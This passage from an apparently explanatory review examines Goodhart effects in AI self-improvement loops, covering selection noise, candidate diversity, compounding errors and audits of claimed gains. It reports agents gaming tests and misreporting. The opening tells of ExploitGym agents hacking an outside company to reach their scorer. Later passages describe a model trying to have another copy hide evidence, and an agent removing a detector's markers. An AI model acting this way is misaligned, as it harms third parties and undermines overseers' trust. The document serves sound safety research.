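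ExploitGym was also an evaluation, not a loop. No agent's score decided what OpenAI would build next, and one agent's success did not count against another's. Candidates in a loop compete for selection, which might discourage them from helping each other. Relying on this would be unwise, since some ExploitGym agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Candidates that a loop tests in parallel should share nothing they can write to.

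Impossible tasks are useful for catching cheating, but they also leave an agent that wants to pass with no honest way to do so. In this incident, they usually prompted the search for a cheat. Giving credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible would reduce the pressure to cheat while still catching agents that do.

### Does cheating on tests spread to other conduct?

The ExploitGym agents began by looking for a way to pass a test and ended by breaking into an outside company. They recognised that this was out of scope and unethical, but went ahead because it might help with the scorer and because they were inclined to help each other. This was a serious escalation, but it was still aimed at scoring well. Test exploitation would have spread to other conduct if a model that had learned it also behaved worse when nothing was being scored.

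METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol offers suggestive evidence of a link between cheating in tests and concealing misbehaviour. The model had done both, and incidents reported by OpenAI included attempts to tell another copy of the model to hide evidence. But finding both behaviours in one model doesn't show that either caused the other. To test for a causal link, researchers would need to train one copy of a model on tests with exploitable flaws and another on sound tests, then compare them on unrelated work.

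In a self-improvement loop, how easily people can find and remove an exploit depends on what successors inherit. The Darwin Gödel Machine changes only the code around fixed language models, so a successful exploit can pass to later agents as a tool or an instruction, which somebody can read and delete. A loop that retrains the model on its own successful attempts could pass on a more general tendency to exploit tests, which nobody could find by reading the code.

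### Ability as well as number

A loop is more likely to include a candidate that exploits the test when it has more candidates or when each candidate is more able. If greater ability raises each candidate's chance of finding an exploit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, the probability that at least one candidate in a round of 16 finds one rises from 1.6 to 56 per cent. The risk therefore rises even when K is constant in a system whose purpose is to make its candidates more able.

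More capable candidates may also be better at recognizing tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that evaluation awareness rises with model size as a power law, in a sample that includes Llama 3.1 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) argues against this because the earlier study typically covered only one or two sizes from each family, and it finds no simple rise across the families it examines. The objection is sound, since any increase between two points fits a power law. The evidence supports at most a loose association between evaluation awareness and model size.

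Gao and colleagues found no sign that stronger models exploit their evaluator more. The gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. But both models were too weak to use adversarial strategies, so the comparison does not cover the range where ability would matter most.

Greater ability can also reduce cheating, because a more able candidate can solve more tasks honestly and has less to gain from cheating on those. This does not help where the task is impossible or the exploit still takes less effort than the work. The net effect is uncertain, but an operator who sees scores rise has reason to inspect winners more closely, because honest improvement and cheating have both become more likely explanations.

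### Secret and simple measures

Garrabrant suggests keeping the measure secret from adversaries that are not superintelligent, just as an employer might hide its evaluation criteria from staff. In the Campbell's-law model, secrecy works completely because a proposer that cannot predict X cannot match its feature to the test's errors, and the winner has the feature only half the time.

A secret measure can be hard to protect from the candidates it tests. GPT-5.6 Sol used some of its intermediate submissions to uncover information about a hidden set of tests. The ExploitGym agents did not know how their scorer worked, so they thought the answer they already had would fail. This may have kept many of them from submitting it, but not knowing how the scorer worked was also their main reason to attack Hugging Face. Many of the runs stopped abruptly, so it is unclear what the agents would have submitted.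 Secrecy can deter cheating, but it can also give candidates a reason to steal the measure, so an operator who relies on secrecy also needs secure infrastructure.

A loop leaks information about its measure even if no one gains unauthorized access. Each choice of one candidate out of 16 can reveal up to 4 bits, so 13 such choices could in principle convey the answers to 50 yes-or-no questions. Real choices depend on noisy totals and reveal much less. A proposer that sees the grades, as the outer agent in AIDE² does, learns considerably more than one that sees only the winner. Withholding the grades would slow the leak but make diagnosis worse, and changing the evaluator during the search would make old information less useful.

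Garrabrant's other suggestion is to pick a very simple measure and optimise it so hard that a candidate carrying anything extra loses to one that doesn't. He stresses that it is not a good plan. Suppose half of 1,000 candidates carry an unwanted feature that lowers their score by 0.3 points, the spread of ability is 3 points, and the test has no error. The winner still carries the feature about 42 per cent of the time. Selection quickly removes a feature that lowers scores a lot, but it has little effect on one that lowers them slightly, and measurement error would weaken that effect further.

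Simplicity does not prevent exploits either. The speed of a GPU kernel in isolation is about as simple as a measure can be, yet more than half of the starting agent's cases in the AIDE² experiment counted as reward hacking. Optimising such a measure as hard as possible also risks the extremal effect, as Garrabrant acknowledges. His other suggestion, secrecy, is more useful for a loop, provided that candidates cannot reach the scorer and the operator assumes that they will eventually learn something about the scorer.

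## Does a more varied pool of candidates help or harm?

The operator of a self-improvement loop decides how many candidates to test and can also influence how much they differ, for instance by drawing them from several parents. This diversity helps when candidates differ in true ability, because the loop can then select the more able ones, but it can harm when they differ in how far their scores depart from that ability, because the loop may then select a candidate whose score is inflated.

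### Variety in ability and variety in error

Suppose again that a loop tests 16 candidates with pass rates near 40 per cent on 50 tasks. If the standard deviation of their ability, s, is 3 points, the winner's real lead over the average candidate is 2.1 points, and its score overstates that lead by 11.3 points. If s is 9 points, the same formulas give a real lead of 12.6 points and an overstatement of 7.5. The overstatement falls because ability accounts for a larger share of the differences between scores.

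Suppose that s stays at 3 points, but the candidates also differ in how well their habits suit this benchmark, with a standard deviation of 8.5 points. One agent might be better than the others at using the web framework that appears most often in the benchmark, but no better at anything else.

| What varies | Measured lead | Real lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability by 3 points | 13.4 | 2.1 | 11.3 |
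| Ability by 9 points | 20.1 | 12.6 | 7.5 |
| Ability by 3 points, fit to the benchmark by 8.5 | 20.1 | 1.4 | 18.7 |

An operator who sees a measured lead of 20.1 points can't tell from the scores whether the real lead is 12.6 points or 1.4. Hu and Tang's correction, calculated from a loop's logs, would predict 12.6 points in both cases because it treats all the spread in scores beyond the noise as ability.

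Bolder edits make candidates vary more in ability, but they probably also break more things. In the example, raising s from 3 to 9 points adds 10.5 points to the winner's real lead, so it helps only if the average candidate gets worse by less than 10.5 points.

Hu and Tang's data suggest that the spread, s, matters. Across 12 settings, s ranged from 0.6 to 9.5 points. The average rewrite after the first round lost between 0.2 and 1.9 points in the four settings with s below 3, and between 2.3 and 13.5 points in the other eight. All four low-spread settings used the bank-message task, so the task may explain the pattern better than the spread does.

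In the worst setting, the spread s was 7.1 points and the average loss was 13.5. Even with a perfect test and normally distributed effects, the best of four such rewrites would be about 6 points worse than the incumbent. In a mathematics setting with a similar spread (7.5 points) but an average loss of only 2.3, the best of four would be about 5 points better than the incumbent.

### Candidates that make the same mistakes

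Candidates that resemble each other tend to pass and fail the same tasks, so their errors are correlated. Hu and Tang write a candidate's measured gain over the incumbent as

true gain + c + η

where c is the error that all the candidates in a round share and η is the candidate's own. The shared error does not affect the choice of winner, but it can make a whole round look like progress.

They estimate both from results on individual tasks. Let v be the per-task variance of the difference between a candidate's result and the incumbent's, and let w be half the per-task variance of the difference between two candidates' results. On n tasks, η has variance w/n and c has variance (v − w)/n. The ratio w/v was between 0.44 and 0.60.

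Under Hu and Tang's definitions, a ratio of 0.5 means that two candidates differ from each other as much as they differ from the incumbent. The ratio was below 0.5 in only three of the 12 settings, so their claim that the candidates resemble one another more than they resemble the incumbent holds only in those three. The shared error therefore seems to come mostly from subtracting the same incumbent's score from every candidate's, not from the rewrites being near-copies of each other.

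Image classification provides better evidence about near-copies. For almost a decade, researchers compared classifiers on the same test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When other researchers built a new test set, they found little or no overfitting to the old one. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation.

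If someone fixes k models in advance and tests them on n images, the largest error among their scores is of the order of √(ln k/n). For 1,000 models and 50,000 images, this is about 1.2 percentage points. If each new model can depend on earlier results, the worst case is of the order of √(k/n), or about 14 percentage points. The usual proof of the first bound adds up each model's chance of getting a misleading score. When two models make nearly the same mistakes, images that inflate one model's score also inflate the other's, so the sum counts the same chance error twice.

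Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85 per cent of the images. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62 per cent. By the standard calculation, researchers can test about 257,000 models on the same 50,000 images and be 95 per cent confident that every score is within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Taking the agreement between models into account raises that limit to about four times as many. Assuming that every model gets the easy images right and makes independent mistakes on the rest raises it to about 100 million, but real models fit this stronger assumption only roughly.

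They also examined an automated search for network designs, which is closer to a self-improvement loop. Twenty randomly chosen models from the search agreed on 97.5 per cent of the images, and the 20 highest-scoring ones agreed on 97.6 per cent. These levels of agreement allow about 10 and 12 times as many models, respectively, as the standard calculation. Much of the agreement reflects high accuracy, since independent models that are right 96.8 per cent of the time would agree on 93.8 per cent of the images. In both experiments, the models disagreed about 40 per cent as often as independent ones would.

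The same pattern would considerably change the 50-task example. Independent candidates with pass rates of 40 per cent disagree on 48 per cent of tasks. If candidates disagreed on only 19 per cent, with s at 3 points, the winner's overstatement would fall from 11.3 to 6.4 points and its real lead would rise from 2.1 to 3.0. At that lower rate of disagreement, the luckiest of 16 equally able candidates would gain about as much from chance as the luckiest of four or five independent ones.

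For a given spread of ability, shared mistakes are useful. But using near-copies also limits that spread. Two candidates that disagree on 2 per cent of tasks can differ in pass rate by at most 2 points, so luck has less effect on which one the loop selects, but there is also less difference in ability to select for. Mania and colleagues note that 85 per cent agreement still allows a 15-point difference.

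These results apply less well to coding agents, because the language models inside them sample their answers. Suppose an agent always passes or always fails 30 of 50 tasks and has an even chance of passing each of the other 20. Its score then has a standard deviation of 4.5 points between runs. If a loop tests 16 identical copies, the best scorer will, on average, beat the mean score by 7.9 points purely by chance. Hu and Tang also expect this randomness to worsen the winner's curse, but they did not test agents.

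Errors that all candidates share are also harder to detect. When a loop reuses its tasks, a shared error can inflate the reported gain of whichever candidate wins, and comparing the candidates can't reveal it. In 151 runs with 16-item tests, the correction from the logs removed nearly all the overstatement on average. In individual settings, it was still off by −8.5 to +5.8 points, which Hu and Tang attribute to the shared error.

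### What the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive adds

Zhang and colleagues compared the Darwin Gödel Machine with two less varied versions. One keeps the archive but always picks the highest-scoring agent as the parent. The other has no archive and always edits the latest agent that can still edit code.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
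| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |

The large gap between the full system and the version without an archive overstates the value of diversity. Without an archive, the system builds on its latest working version however badly it scores, so it loses selection as well as variety. A fairer comparison is with a version that always chooses the best scorer, because it keeps selection. The full system beats that version by 10.3 points on SWE-bench and by 8 on Polyglot, where 8 points is four tasks.

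The runs also differed in cost, at about $22,000 for the full system on SWE-bench and about $10,000 for the run without an archive. In the full system, 51.3 per cent of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent without the archive, so the full system had more working candidates to choose from. The archive alone can't explain the higher share, because it was also 32.5 per cent in a version that kept the archive but had the starting agent make every edit.

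Zhang and colleagues keep low-scoring agents because a change that lowers the score now may make a later improvement possible. The line leading to their best SWE-bench agent included two such drops, and a system that always branched from the top scorer probably wouldn't have followed it. An archive can also hold several attempts at one idea, and these can score very differently, as different versions of a finer-grained editing tool did.

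Noise in the scores is a further reason to build on agents other than the top scorer, even if nobody can predict which agents will have good descendants. On 60 tasks, a score near 40 per cent has a standard error of 6.3 points, so an agent that scores 5 points below another may well be the better one. A system that always picks the top scorer keeps building on a lucky agent until another beats its score. The Darwin Gödel Machine moves on sooner because each working child an agent produces makes that agent less likely to be chosen again.

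However, all the scores in the table come from selection tasks. The full system's gain on the Polyglot selection tasks overstated its gain on the whole benchmark by 7.5 points, almost as much as its 8-point margin over the version that always chooses the best scorer. That version's score is presumably inflated too, so the margin may be real, but nobody can tell how much of it would remain on held-out tasks.

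### Learning from other lineages

An archive can also let agents learn from one another. In the Mendel Gödel Machine, comparing two agents lets one lineage adopt what worked in another, provided both agents have tried the same task. Liu and colleagues therefore steer evaluation towards tasks that some agent has already failed, which makes shared tasks more common without extra tests.

Removing this comparison lowered the final score on the 60-task Polyglot subset from 93.2 to 74.6 per cent. Removing the comparison of one agent's attempts at different tasks lowered it to 79.7 per cent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, an earlier system with an archive but neither comparison, reached 77.9 per cent. This is higher than the 74.6 per cent from a system that still had one of the comparisons, which is odd and suggests that differences of a few points are noise. The 18.6-point drop is much larger, but Liu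 and colleagues acknowledge that they could do only a few independent runs.

The Mendel agent evolved on Polyglot averaged 40.9 per cent on two other coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual. The starting agent averaged 29.2 per cent, and the Huxley agent, also evolved on Polyglot, averaged 28.3. This is good evidence that the comparisons improved the Mendel agent's coding beyond Polyglot. It is weaker evidence about the effect of diversity, because both systems kept archives and differed in how they used them.

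### The missing measurement

None of these four studies measured how inflation on held-out tasks changes with candidate diversity. Hu and Tang measured inflation in hundreds of runs but did not deliberately vary diversity. Mania and colleagues calculated how many models a test set is guaranteed to support, which is not a measurement of overfitting. The two studies of agents changed how a system uses its archive but did not track how inflation varied with the archive's diversity.

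A direct test would run the same loop with the same number of candidates and tasks, drawing the candidates from one parent in some runs and from many in others. It would measure the spread of held-out scores, how often candidates disagree on individual tasks, and the winner's inflation. The first two should be kept separate because a single "diversity" figure would mix differences in ability with differences in error. Hu and Tang have published their run records, so a preliminary version might need only a new analysis of those records.

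### What to expect from each effect

For the regressional effect, the noise model implies that variety in ability helps and separate errors harm. There is also some indirect evidence from measurement. With 16 items and an error variance of 0.08 per item for η, less than 1 per cent of the winner's lead is real when the spread in ability is 0.6 points, compared with 49 per cent when it is 7 points. Differences in spread could therefore account for most of the range from 1 to 51 per cent in Hu and Tang's settings.

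The extremal effect should grow worse if a wider search brings in more rare strategies that score well without ability. This prediction is only theoretical. If variety raises the share of candidates that use a trick from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the chance that a pool of 16 contains at least one rises from 1.6 to 15 per cent. The wider search may still be worth the risk. With 800 tasks and a trick that leaves its user 10 points below average, the expected real lead is 4.4 points when s is 3 and the trick is rare, and 11.8 points when s is 9 and the trick is ten times as common. If the extra variety brings in only tricks and no ability, the lead falls to 2.4 points.

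Variety does little to prevent the causal effect, because a candidate that exploits the scorer can win however different its rivals are. Variety helps after someone discovers the exploit, because some candidates may not have inherited it. If every candidate descends from the one that introduced the exploit, the operator has to discard them all or remove it from each. When the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent 114 removed the detector's markers, the archive still held agent 96, which had partly fixed the underlying problem and did not descend from agent 114. This is a single observed case, and the rest of the argument is reasoning.

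No measurement or derivation of the adversarial effect covers realistic agents. A proposer with its own aim could vary everything except the feature it wants to pass on, so the pool would look diverse but every candidate would carry that feature. Using several proposers should help if their aims differ. For example, if 4 of 16 candidates carry a feature that does not affect the score or correlate with ability, the winner carries it a quarter of the time. Proposers built on the same language model may well share an aim, so giving them different prompts would be a weaker safeguard than using different models.

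## Do the errors build up from one generation to the next?

Errors build up across generations if accepted changes do more harm than good on average. This can happen even when every accepted change outscored the version it replaced. A self-improvement loop that picks one bad successor and then stops loses a few points. If it continues, later candidates inherit that successor's faults and only have to beat a weaker version.

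### When every proposal does harm

Hu and Tang derive the rate of loss for a simple worst case. Every proposal lowers the true pass rate by the same amount, |μ|, so only luck separates the candidates. Each generation, the loop draws a fresh set of tasks and accepts the top scorer if it beats the incumbent. If this happens with probability p, the true pass rate falls on average by

|μ|p

per generation, while every accepted change shows a measured gain.

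When the errors in the measured gains are independent, p = 1 − Φ(|μ|/e)^K, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. Suppose that each proposal costs 2 points and that e is 6.93 points on 50 tasks and 1.73 on 800, as in the earlier examples. The expected losses over ten generations, in points, are:

| Candidates per generation | 50 tasks | 800 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 | 2.5 |
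| 4 | 17.2 | 8.2 |
| 16 | 20.0 | 17.6 |

Extra candidates only do harm here, because there is no better candidate to find. With 16 candidates and 50 tasks, each accepted change has a measured gain of about 10 points on average. Adding up these gains would give an improvement of 100 points for a system that had lost 20. The incumbent's score on each new set of tasks would show the decline, since luck on old tasks does not carry over to new ones.

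The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Most loops reuse their tasks, so an incumbent that scored well by luck keeps its inflated score and is harder to replace, which may slow the decline. The harm per proposal is also unlikely to stay constant, because a system that has got worse should be easier to improve. If the candidates differed in ability as in the earlier 50-task example, the winner's real lead of 2.1 points would almost exactly offset the 2-point loss.

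Hu and Tang saw a decline on one task in exploratory runs, but not in their pre-registered ones. The theorem is therefore better evidence that a loop can gradually get worse unnoticed than that this usually happens.

### Losses outside the time limit

The true score can also fall when the measurements contain no noise. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) treat agents as programs, and the loop's acceptance test as a program that must always finish. They prove that no such test can accept every true improvement and reject all other programs, because a candidate could run the test on itself, then behave badly if accepted and well if rejected.

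A time limit and a finite list of proposals remove this obstacle, because a candidate can't run the whole test on itself before time runs out. The loop can then reliably find a proposal that improves the time-limited score whenever the list contains one. But Moser and colleagues construct a chain of programs in which every update raises that score and lowers the true one. With 2k tasks, the time-limited score rises from 0 to k while the true score falls from 2k to k.

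Here is the chain for six tasks, with a limit of ten minutes and slow solutions that take 30:

| Version | Solved within 10 minutes (the score) | Solved in 30 minutes | Never solved | Solved in total (the goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

With each update, the system gets faster at one task and gives up on another. A coding agent could do something similar by skipping its final checks. That would bring some tasks under the time limit, but the agent would fail others that it used to complete slowly and correctly.

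This is closest to the extremal Goodhart effect, in the form where the measure is too simple. Among ordinary programs, those that solve more tasks in ten minutes probably solve more tasks overall. But the score ignores tasks solved after the ten minutes are up, and the chain moves toward agents that are faster but less able. If a proposer cut the agent's checks because it had read about timeouts in the logs, the effect would be causal.

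The proof shows only that such a chain exists. A loop that started from version 0 might instead find an update that makes all six tasks fast. But a perfect test of the time-limited score would accept every step of the decline, so measuring the same score more accurately would not prevent it.

Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the short limit for each round and occasionally re-testing with a longer one. A one-hour limit would show the true scores of 6, 5, 4 and 3. A 20-minute limit would show the same rising scores as the ten-minute one, so the longer limit has to be longer than slow solutions take, and the operator may not know how long that is. It is still an open question how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to the re-testing schedule.

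### Undoing earlier changes

Re-testing helps most when the loop can go back to an earlier version. Undoing bad changes was already a problem for EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980 that could modify its own rules of thumb. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) reports that EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive changes by hand.

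In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and colleagues automated this with the success-story algorithm. At each checkpoint, it undoes recent self-modifications that have not led to a higher long-term rate of reward. This should limit the drift in Hu and Tang's example, because a harmful change that got through by luck will lead to less reward later. The algorithm would not have stopped the six-task decline if the reward was the time-limited score, because that score does rise at every step.

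Undoing changes also fails if the judge makes too many mistakes in the same direction. *How a Biased Judge Silently Disables Skill Retirement in Self-Evolving Agents* studies agents that accumulate skills and discard those that don't help. Discarding still worked when the judge erred in both directions, but it stopped working once the rate at which the judge let failures pass crossed a sharp threshold, however much data the agent collected.

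Suppose the agent discards any skill that appears to fail more than half the time, and a bad skill succeeds in 30 per cent of its uses. If the judge misjudges 20 per cent of successes and 20 per cent of failures, the skill appears to succeed 38 per cent of the time, and the agent eventually discards it. If the judge instead passes 30 per cent of failures and makes no other errors, the skill appears to succeed 51 per cent of the time, and more data only strengthens the apparent case for keeping it.

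### High scorers and good ancestors

A loop may also select parents that score well but produce poor descendants. Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent better at coding is also better at modifying itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tests how well an agent's benchmark score predicts the performance of its descendants.

They borrow the biologist Julian Huxley's term "clade" for an agent together with all its descendants. An agent's clade metaproductivity is the expected performance of the agent the system would pick from that clade at the end of the run. Under some simplifying assumptions, including that only the final agent's performance matters, knowing this value would be enough to reproduce the decisions of Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine.

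The system has to estimate the value, which it does by pooling the test results of the whole clade. For example, if an agent passes 24 of 60 tests and its descendants pass 12 of 60, the estimate is 36/120, or 30 per cent. If another agent passes only 20 of 60 but its descendants pass 28 of 60, the estimate is 48/120, or 40 per cent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore favours the second agent, although a system that used only the agents' own scores would favour the first. It also adds some randomness to the choice, so that clades with few results are sometimes chosen.

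After the runs, Wang, Piękos and colleagues compared these predictors with the best score that each agent's descendants had reached. To keep the clade estimate from predicting itself, they left out the agent's own results and the branch that contained its best descendant. The correlations, weighted by the number of tests behind each prediction, were:

| Predictor | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
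|---|---|---|
| Score-based measure of the Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Score-based measure of SICA, a similar system | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Clade estimate | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Without the weights, the clade estimate's correlation was 0.51 on SWE-bench, not far above SICA's 0.44, and 0.87 on Polyglot.

The weak correlations for agents' own scores don't prove that coding and self-improvement are different abilities. If agents' true pass rates had a standard deviation of 3 points and exactly determined their descendants' performance, noise on a 60-task test would still limit the correlation to √(9/49), or 0.43, which is close to the highest observed value. The clade estimate uses more results, so it is less noisy, which could explain much of its advantage. Testing a few parents on several hundred tasks would help to distinguish the effect of noise from a real difference between the two abilities.

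The clade estimate's correlation may also be too high, because the system gives more descendants to clades it rates highly, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of a few. Pooling results the loop already has is still a sensible way to choose parents, whichever explanation is right.

The gains from choosing this way are less certain. All three systems started from the same agent and were limited to 800 task runs. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent scored 56.7 per cent, compared with 53.3 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's and 50.0 for SICA's. On Polyglot, the scores were 30.5, 27.1 and 25.4 per cent. The lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench is two tasks. The difference in computing time there was larger, with 517 allocated processor-hours against the Darwin Gödel Machine's 1,231, but part of it came from running edits and tests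 in parallel.

### What a system that never changes appears to gain

Several audits from 2026 check whether reported self-improvement is real. In one that Hu and Tang cite, Arce (2026) reviewed 41 papers and concluded that most fall into two or more evaluation traps.

An unchanged model is an especially useful control. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B for three rounds on its own solutions to mathematics problems, and gave an untrained copy the same tests. When they judged each of 200 problems by a single answer, the untrained copy appeared to lose the ability to solve nine problems and gain the ability to solve six from one test to the next. The main cause was that the server processed requests in batches, which can change an answer even with random sampling switched off. Estimating the success rate on each problem from 128 answers reduced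 the apparent changes to one loss and no gains.

A common test for new abilities counts the problems that a model never solved before training and solves at least once afterwards. By this test, the untrained copy "learned" 7 of 25 problems. Requiring two successes reduced the figure to zero in that comparison, but the figure under this stricter rule averaged 5.8 per cent over 110 comparisons between tests of the untrained model. A control run only once can therefore mislead researchers, just as a single noisy score can.

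Xu and colleagues then pooled 11 tests of the untrained model, which gave 1,408 answers per problem, and looked for significant improvements on individual problems. They found that training on a larger model's solutions improved results on 8 to 11 of the 22 competition problems that the untrained model rarely or never solved, depending on the run, while self-training improved results on at most two. Self-training seems mainly to have made existing abilities more reliable. But on the ten problems that the untrained model had never solved, the difference was too small to be significant.

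Average scores also hid real losses. On 1,163 problems, one form of self-training raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, but the model failed 106 that it had solved before. An untrained model tested equally often typically failed about eight it had solved before. The researchers chose problems near the limit of the model's ability, so ordinary tasks would probably show fewer losses. Three rounds are too few to tell whether such losses keep building up.

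One method, which rewarded answers that agreed with the majority of the model's own answers, did get progressively worse. On the competition problems, all three runs ended in endless repetition. Late in one run, the accuracy of the majority answer rose from 77.9 to 85.1 per cent, while the share of test answers that hit the length limit rose from 47 to 96 per cent. An operator who watched only the training signal would have thought the model was improving.

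Length limits can also make training look worse than it is. The model that learned from the larger model's solutions picked up their long-winded style, and the share of its answers that were cut off rose from 16.5 to 65.3 per cent, which at first made the most effective training look the most harmful.

### Better agents or more attempts?

Sometimes a loop's gain comes from trying the same tasks repeatedly and not from a better agent. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compare loops that rewrite an agent's harness, the code around its language model, with simpler ways to spend the same budget. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and allowed five attempts per task. The average scores of three models, in per cent, were:

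| Method | Without access to the benchmark's tests | With access |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original harness | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Best of five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Harness evolved over five rounds | 67.4 | 69.7 |

Without the tests, the model itself had to choose among its five attempts. With them, the researchers could select any attempt that passed.

Reaching 82.0 per cent requires checking each attempt against the benchmark's own tests, so it is not a fair standard for an evolved harness, which people can reuse on tasks that have no tests. The more telling result is that evolution with the tests gained only 2.1 points over the original harness, even on the tasks it had used for feedback. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also report limited generalisation to held-out tasks.

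The tests covered one evolution method over five rounds, so longer runs might do better. Harness evolution was also more useful in long games. Adapting the harness to each game beat repeated attempts with a fixed harness by 80 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent has to discover, and by 11 per cent on games from the EdgeBench benchmark.

### Notes that mislead later tasks

Errors can build up even when a loop doesn't select among candidates. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) study web-browsing agents that write notes after each task and consult them later. They ran two such methods and a baseline without notes three times in each setting. The spread between runs was larger with notes in 17 of 24 comparisons. On one group of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points for the baseline and 7.8 points for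 ReasoningBank, one of the two methods.

Three runs give a poor estimate of spread, and both methods shared the same baseline runs, so this count is only suggestive. But there is a plausible mechanism, since a chance success or failure early in a run changes the notes, which then affect how the agent handles later tasks.

Task order made a clearer difference. In WebArena's default order, which starts with easier tasks, ReasoningBank raised the pass rate by 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant. In shuffled orders, it lowered the pass rate by 4.5 points. Some notes recommended programming interfaces that the agent could not call because it could only use a browser.

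Ye and colleagues gave the model that wrote the notes the true outcome of each task, so a biased judge can't explain the drop. Clearer information about the environment and the grading recovered 31 per cent of the loss. Neither method checked whether a note improved performance before keeping it, so the result is better evidence about unchecked memory than about Goodhart's law.

### Gains that carried over

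Other loops have produced gains that extend beyond their selection tasks. In a longer run, the Huxley-Gödel Machine used all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and raised its score on them from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. Wang, Piękos and colleagues then tested the final agent on SWE-bench Lite, excluding the 93 tasks that appear in both benchmarks. It scored 40.1 per cent on the remaining 207, up from the starting agent's 34.8. This gain of 5.3 points was about two-thirds of the gain on the selection tasks, although the two benchmarks may differ in other ways. The human-designed SWE-agent, using the same language model, solved one task fewer than the final agent, scoring 39.6 per cent.

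The Darwin Gödel Machine, the Mendel Gödel Machine and AIDE² also improved on tasks not used for selection. This makes it hard to argue that the gains from self-improvement loops are just accumulated luck.

Different starting points may explain part of the contrast with the audits. The Darwin Gödel Machine began with two basic tools, so many changes could help. The harnesses in the Terminal-Bench study already solved about two-thirds of the tasks, and the web-browsing agent without notes matched earlier agents that used them. If improvements become rarer as a system gets better, as they did after the first rewrite in Hu and Tang's runs, a loop that at first improved a system could later make it gradually worse.

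Most of the transfer results compare only the first agent with the final one, so they would not show whether the true score peaked midway and then fell. Testing every ancestor of the final agent on held-out tasks would show this. With 12 ancestors and 200 tasks, that would take 2,400 task runs, compared with the 8,000 that the Huxley-Gödel Machine used in its longer search.

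## How much does a larger evaluation set help?

A larger selection set reduces the luck in each candidate's score, but further reductions soon require many more tasks. The standard error falls as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. A pass rate near 40 per cent has a standard error of 6.9 points on 50 tasks, and reducing that to 1 point would take 2,400 tasks.

### Tasks needed to detect a small gain

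What matters for a loop is the difference between a candidate and the incumbent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both the same tasks and comparing them task by task, so that hard tasks lower both scores alike. If the two disagree on a share q of the tasks and the true gain is Δ, the difference on a single task has a variance of q − Δ². An 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain, with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, then takes about

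n = 7.85(q − Δ²)/Δ²

tasks. For a gain of 2 points and a disagreement rate of 20 per cent, that is 3,900.

| True gain | Tasks needed if they disagree on 10% | Tasks needed if they disagree on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,950 | 3,900 |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 |
| 10 points | 70 | 150 |

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) makes the same point about language benchmarks in general, that only large improvements are likely to show up on a small test set. In Hu and Tang's runs, the variance per task ranged from about 0.03 to 0.2, so detecting a 2-point gain would have required between 600 and 3,900 items. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's price of $350 for 60 tasks, testing one candidate on 3,900 tasks would cost about $23,000, slightly more than a whole run of that system costs.

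Repeating the same tasks helps less than adding new ones. In an example from Miller where question difficulty is spread evenly, sampling a second answer to every question cuts the variance of the score by a third, while doubling the number of questions halves it. No number of repeats can cut the variance by more than two-thirds in this example.

Related tasks also improve precision less than the same number of independent tasks. On DROP, a reading benchmark with many questions about each passage, the standard error was three times what it would be if the questions were independent. The questions therefore gave about the same precision as one-ninth as many independent questions. The Darwin Gödel Machine's first 60 tasks come from two projects, so they may have a similar problem.

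Validating an improvement also takes more testing as a system improves, because the remaining gains get smaller. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, the expected amount of testing grows at least in proportion to 1/u, where u is the gap between the agent's expected reward and the maximum. An agent that fails 1 per cent of the time could therefore need at least ten times as much testing as one that fails 10 per cent of the time.

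### Loops with 16, 64 and 256 items

Hu and Tang tested the effect of n directly, fixing their design and hypotheses before the first run. They used the same three tasks as before, from the datasets TREC (questions), Banking77 (bank messages) and GSM8K (mathematics). Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters improved their own instructions for 20 rounds, and each condition had eight runs with different random seeds.

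In their earlier, exploratory runs, the model's examples of failures came from the selection set, so a larger set also gave it more information. This time the examples came from a separate pool of 256 items, so changing n affected only the evaluation. Their one notable lapse was writing the analysis script ten minutes after the start, when 16 of the 336 runs had finished.

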